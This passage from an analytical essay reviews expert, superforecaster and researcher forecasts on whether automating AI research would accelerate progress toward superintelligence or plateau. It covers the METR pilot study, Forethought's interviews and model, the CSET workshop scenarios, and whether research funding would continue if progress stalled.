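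The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel again in April and May 2026. In its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, expected this by 2028, and the public by 2037. These are among the few forecasts from people who had seen any of the 2026 systems, but they cover progress toward human-level AI, not what happens after it.

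Good short-term forecasts may not help much with the longer question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in a survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. People can therefore predict next year's benchmark scores about equally well and still disagree about the next thirty years. Human-level AI has not happened yet, so nobody has a track record of predicting what follows it. The stability of the 10 and 60 percent answers also doesn't show that they are accurate. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier without changing their view of the gap that would follow.

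### The pilot study on faster progress

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (METR 2025). It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in training compute with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

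The main question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. That would be three times the earlier pace. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, for instance, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When participants assumed that AI systems had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. The expert forecasters thought threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

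Both groups thought threefold acceleration unlikely even if machines outdid people at month-long research. The deadline explains part of this. The last two-year period that counts starts in January 2027, so a system that took over AI research at the end of that year would have only one year to raise progress over the whole period to the threshold. METR later measured a near doubling of progress at Anthropic, which falls short of the threshold but makes the superforecasters' original forecast of 8 percent look low.

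The two groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were all above 18 percent, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Most experts thought threefold acceleration implied human-level AI, while superforecasters were split. There were so few participants that one or two different answers could have noticeably changed any of these medians.

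### Interviews with AI researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, the company had enough extra chips to run the copies, and its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

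The overall estimates ranged from roughly 2 to 20 times faster progress. The individual answers also show whether each researcher expected the speed-up to last:

| Researcher | Forecast with automated research | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 10 years' in 4 to 5, 30 years' in 10 | 1.5, then 2 to 2.5, then 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times |
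| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years, 10 years' in 3 to 4 | 10, then 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 years' in 1 to 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 times |

Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months, but the next seven years' worth to take about three years, which is only two to two and a half times the normal pace. Researcher 5 expected those seven years' worth to take at most one more year. Most of the five researchers named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main constraint. They disagreed about how much designing better experiments could ease it.

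For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers and nine were academics. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but sixteen interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

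Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers explained the difference by saying that they had watched objections to AI progress fail year after year, and that academics would risk their reputations by taking an intelligence explosion seriously. Sceptics replied that companies exaggerate to please investors, and some company researchers agreed that strong believers are more likely to take jobs there. The sample can't show which explanation is right, because the interviewers approached 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations.

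### Why experts may keep disagreeing

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters in July 2025. In their report on the workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau, even if AI did more and more of the research. They describe four ways automation could go:

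- In an explosion, each improvement helps AI to make the next one, bottlenecks soon give way, and people drop out of the research.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the feedback going, and capabilities level off early.
- Under Amdahl's law, the parts of the work that AI never learns to do set the pace, and people stay closely involved.
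- With an expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The fizzle scenario comes closest to human-level AI without superintelligence, provided that the fizzle happens after AI reaches human level. Toner and colleagues do not discuss how long anyone would keep funding automated AI research in that scenario.

New data may not settle the disagreement. When AI does a larger share of research tasks, people who expect an explosion think this will speed up automating the rest. People who expect a plateau reply that the automated tasks were the ones easy to define and check, so AI has only come closer to the hard ones. OpenAI's figure that agents now finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks fits both views. Toner and colleagues still recommend collecting more data, including on how companies divide research spending among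 staff, AI agents, compute and data.

### How far would an acceleration go?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how fast AI would progress once AI research is fully automated if the stock of chips stayed the same. They give about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the 2020–2024 rate, from compute and software together.

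They ran a simulation many times with values drawn from ranges they considered plausible:

| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limit on software | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 years |

The acceleration ends because r falls by the same amount each time software doubles in quality, reaching zero at the limit. Progress starts to slow when r drops below 1, which can happen long before the limit. With the median values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after less than two years' worth of progress. Halfway there, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. At 90 percent, r is 0.12 and each doubling takes over four times as long as the last.

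Davidson and Houlden assumed the shape of this decline. They say returns could deteriorate much earlier, because some improvements might require huge experiments, or could hold up until software was close to the limit. They also had to guess where the limit is. They started from how much less computation a human brain seems to need to learn than a machine does, then added estimates of how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

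The 60 percent figure is also not independent of the earlier interviews, because Davidson and Houlden used them as one source for the initial speed-up. When asked directly, the five researchers estimated an average speed-up of about 5 times. When Davidson and Houlden combined the researchers' estimates for separate improvements, such as fewer bugs and better experiments, the average was 14 times. The interviews therefore support quite different inputs, depending on how the interviewer asked the question.

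The remaining 40 percent includes cases where progress continues at twice the normal speed but still misses the three-year mark, so it should not be read as the chance of a plateau. The model also leaves out the possibility that current methods stop producing improvements soon after full automation, and it assumes that nobody pauses the research. In the simulation, machine labour rises automatically with software quality, so a huge workforce is still working when no improvements are left to find.

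### What can the forecasts reveal about effort?

If superintelligence arrives, somebody must have kept the research going until then. A person who gives it a 60 percent chance within thirty years must therefore think there is at least a 60 percent chance that research lasts that long or until it succeeds. But the same answer is compatible with very different views about what happens if it doesn't succeed, as these three invented respondents show:

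| Chance that research lasts thirty years or until it succeeds | Chance of superintelligence if it does | Chance of superintelligence | If there is none, chance that research lasted thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The first respondent thinks superintelligence may be too hard to build but expects people to keep trying. The third thinks it is certain to come unless people stop the research, for example with a ban. Grace and colleagues' survey can't distinguish them. None of these surveys collected the answers in the last column, which are the ones that matter here.

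Survey respondents also estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. All five inputs seemed important, but Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question. The answers are about how much effort contributed to past progress, so they don't show whether anyone would supply that effort after progress slowed.

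The pilot study also covered the inputs to AI. Both groups of forecasters thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and METR noted that even the existing pace of progress required investment that might be unsustainable. But compute could keep growing for decades without growing faster, so this is not a forecast of a decline.

The interviews provide more direct but informal evidence. One of Forethought's five researchers expected AI companies to put some of their machine workers on profitable jobs to buy more compute. Others pointed out that a company with human-level AI could also use it for work other than research. In Field and colleagues' study, ten participants mentioned that chips serving customers can't do research at the same time, and ten mentioned that the companies need investment and revenue. A start-up founder said that the companies "need to raise another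 $20 billion every year", which makes it expensive to keep a good model for internal use.

These researchers were discussing whether companies would release their best models, but the same trade-off between using chips for research and using them to serve customers would apply at a plateau. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If further research stopped improving the models, that work would be worth less, and serving customers would become the better use of the chips.

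Forecasters have also predicted AI revenue, but only while models were improving. In the 2025 survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated revenue growth. Their median forecast for human-level AI was 2030. Research budgets after decades without much progress would probably be even harder to predict than revenue over a single year.

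A forecasting platform could still ask about this directly: if the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than five points in five years, how much will frontier developers spend on research compute in the fifth year, as a share of their highest earlier spending? A second version could add the condition that no government has restricted the research. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much of the expected decline came from government restrictions and how much from funders losing interest.
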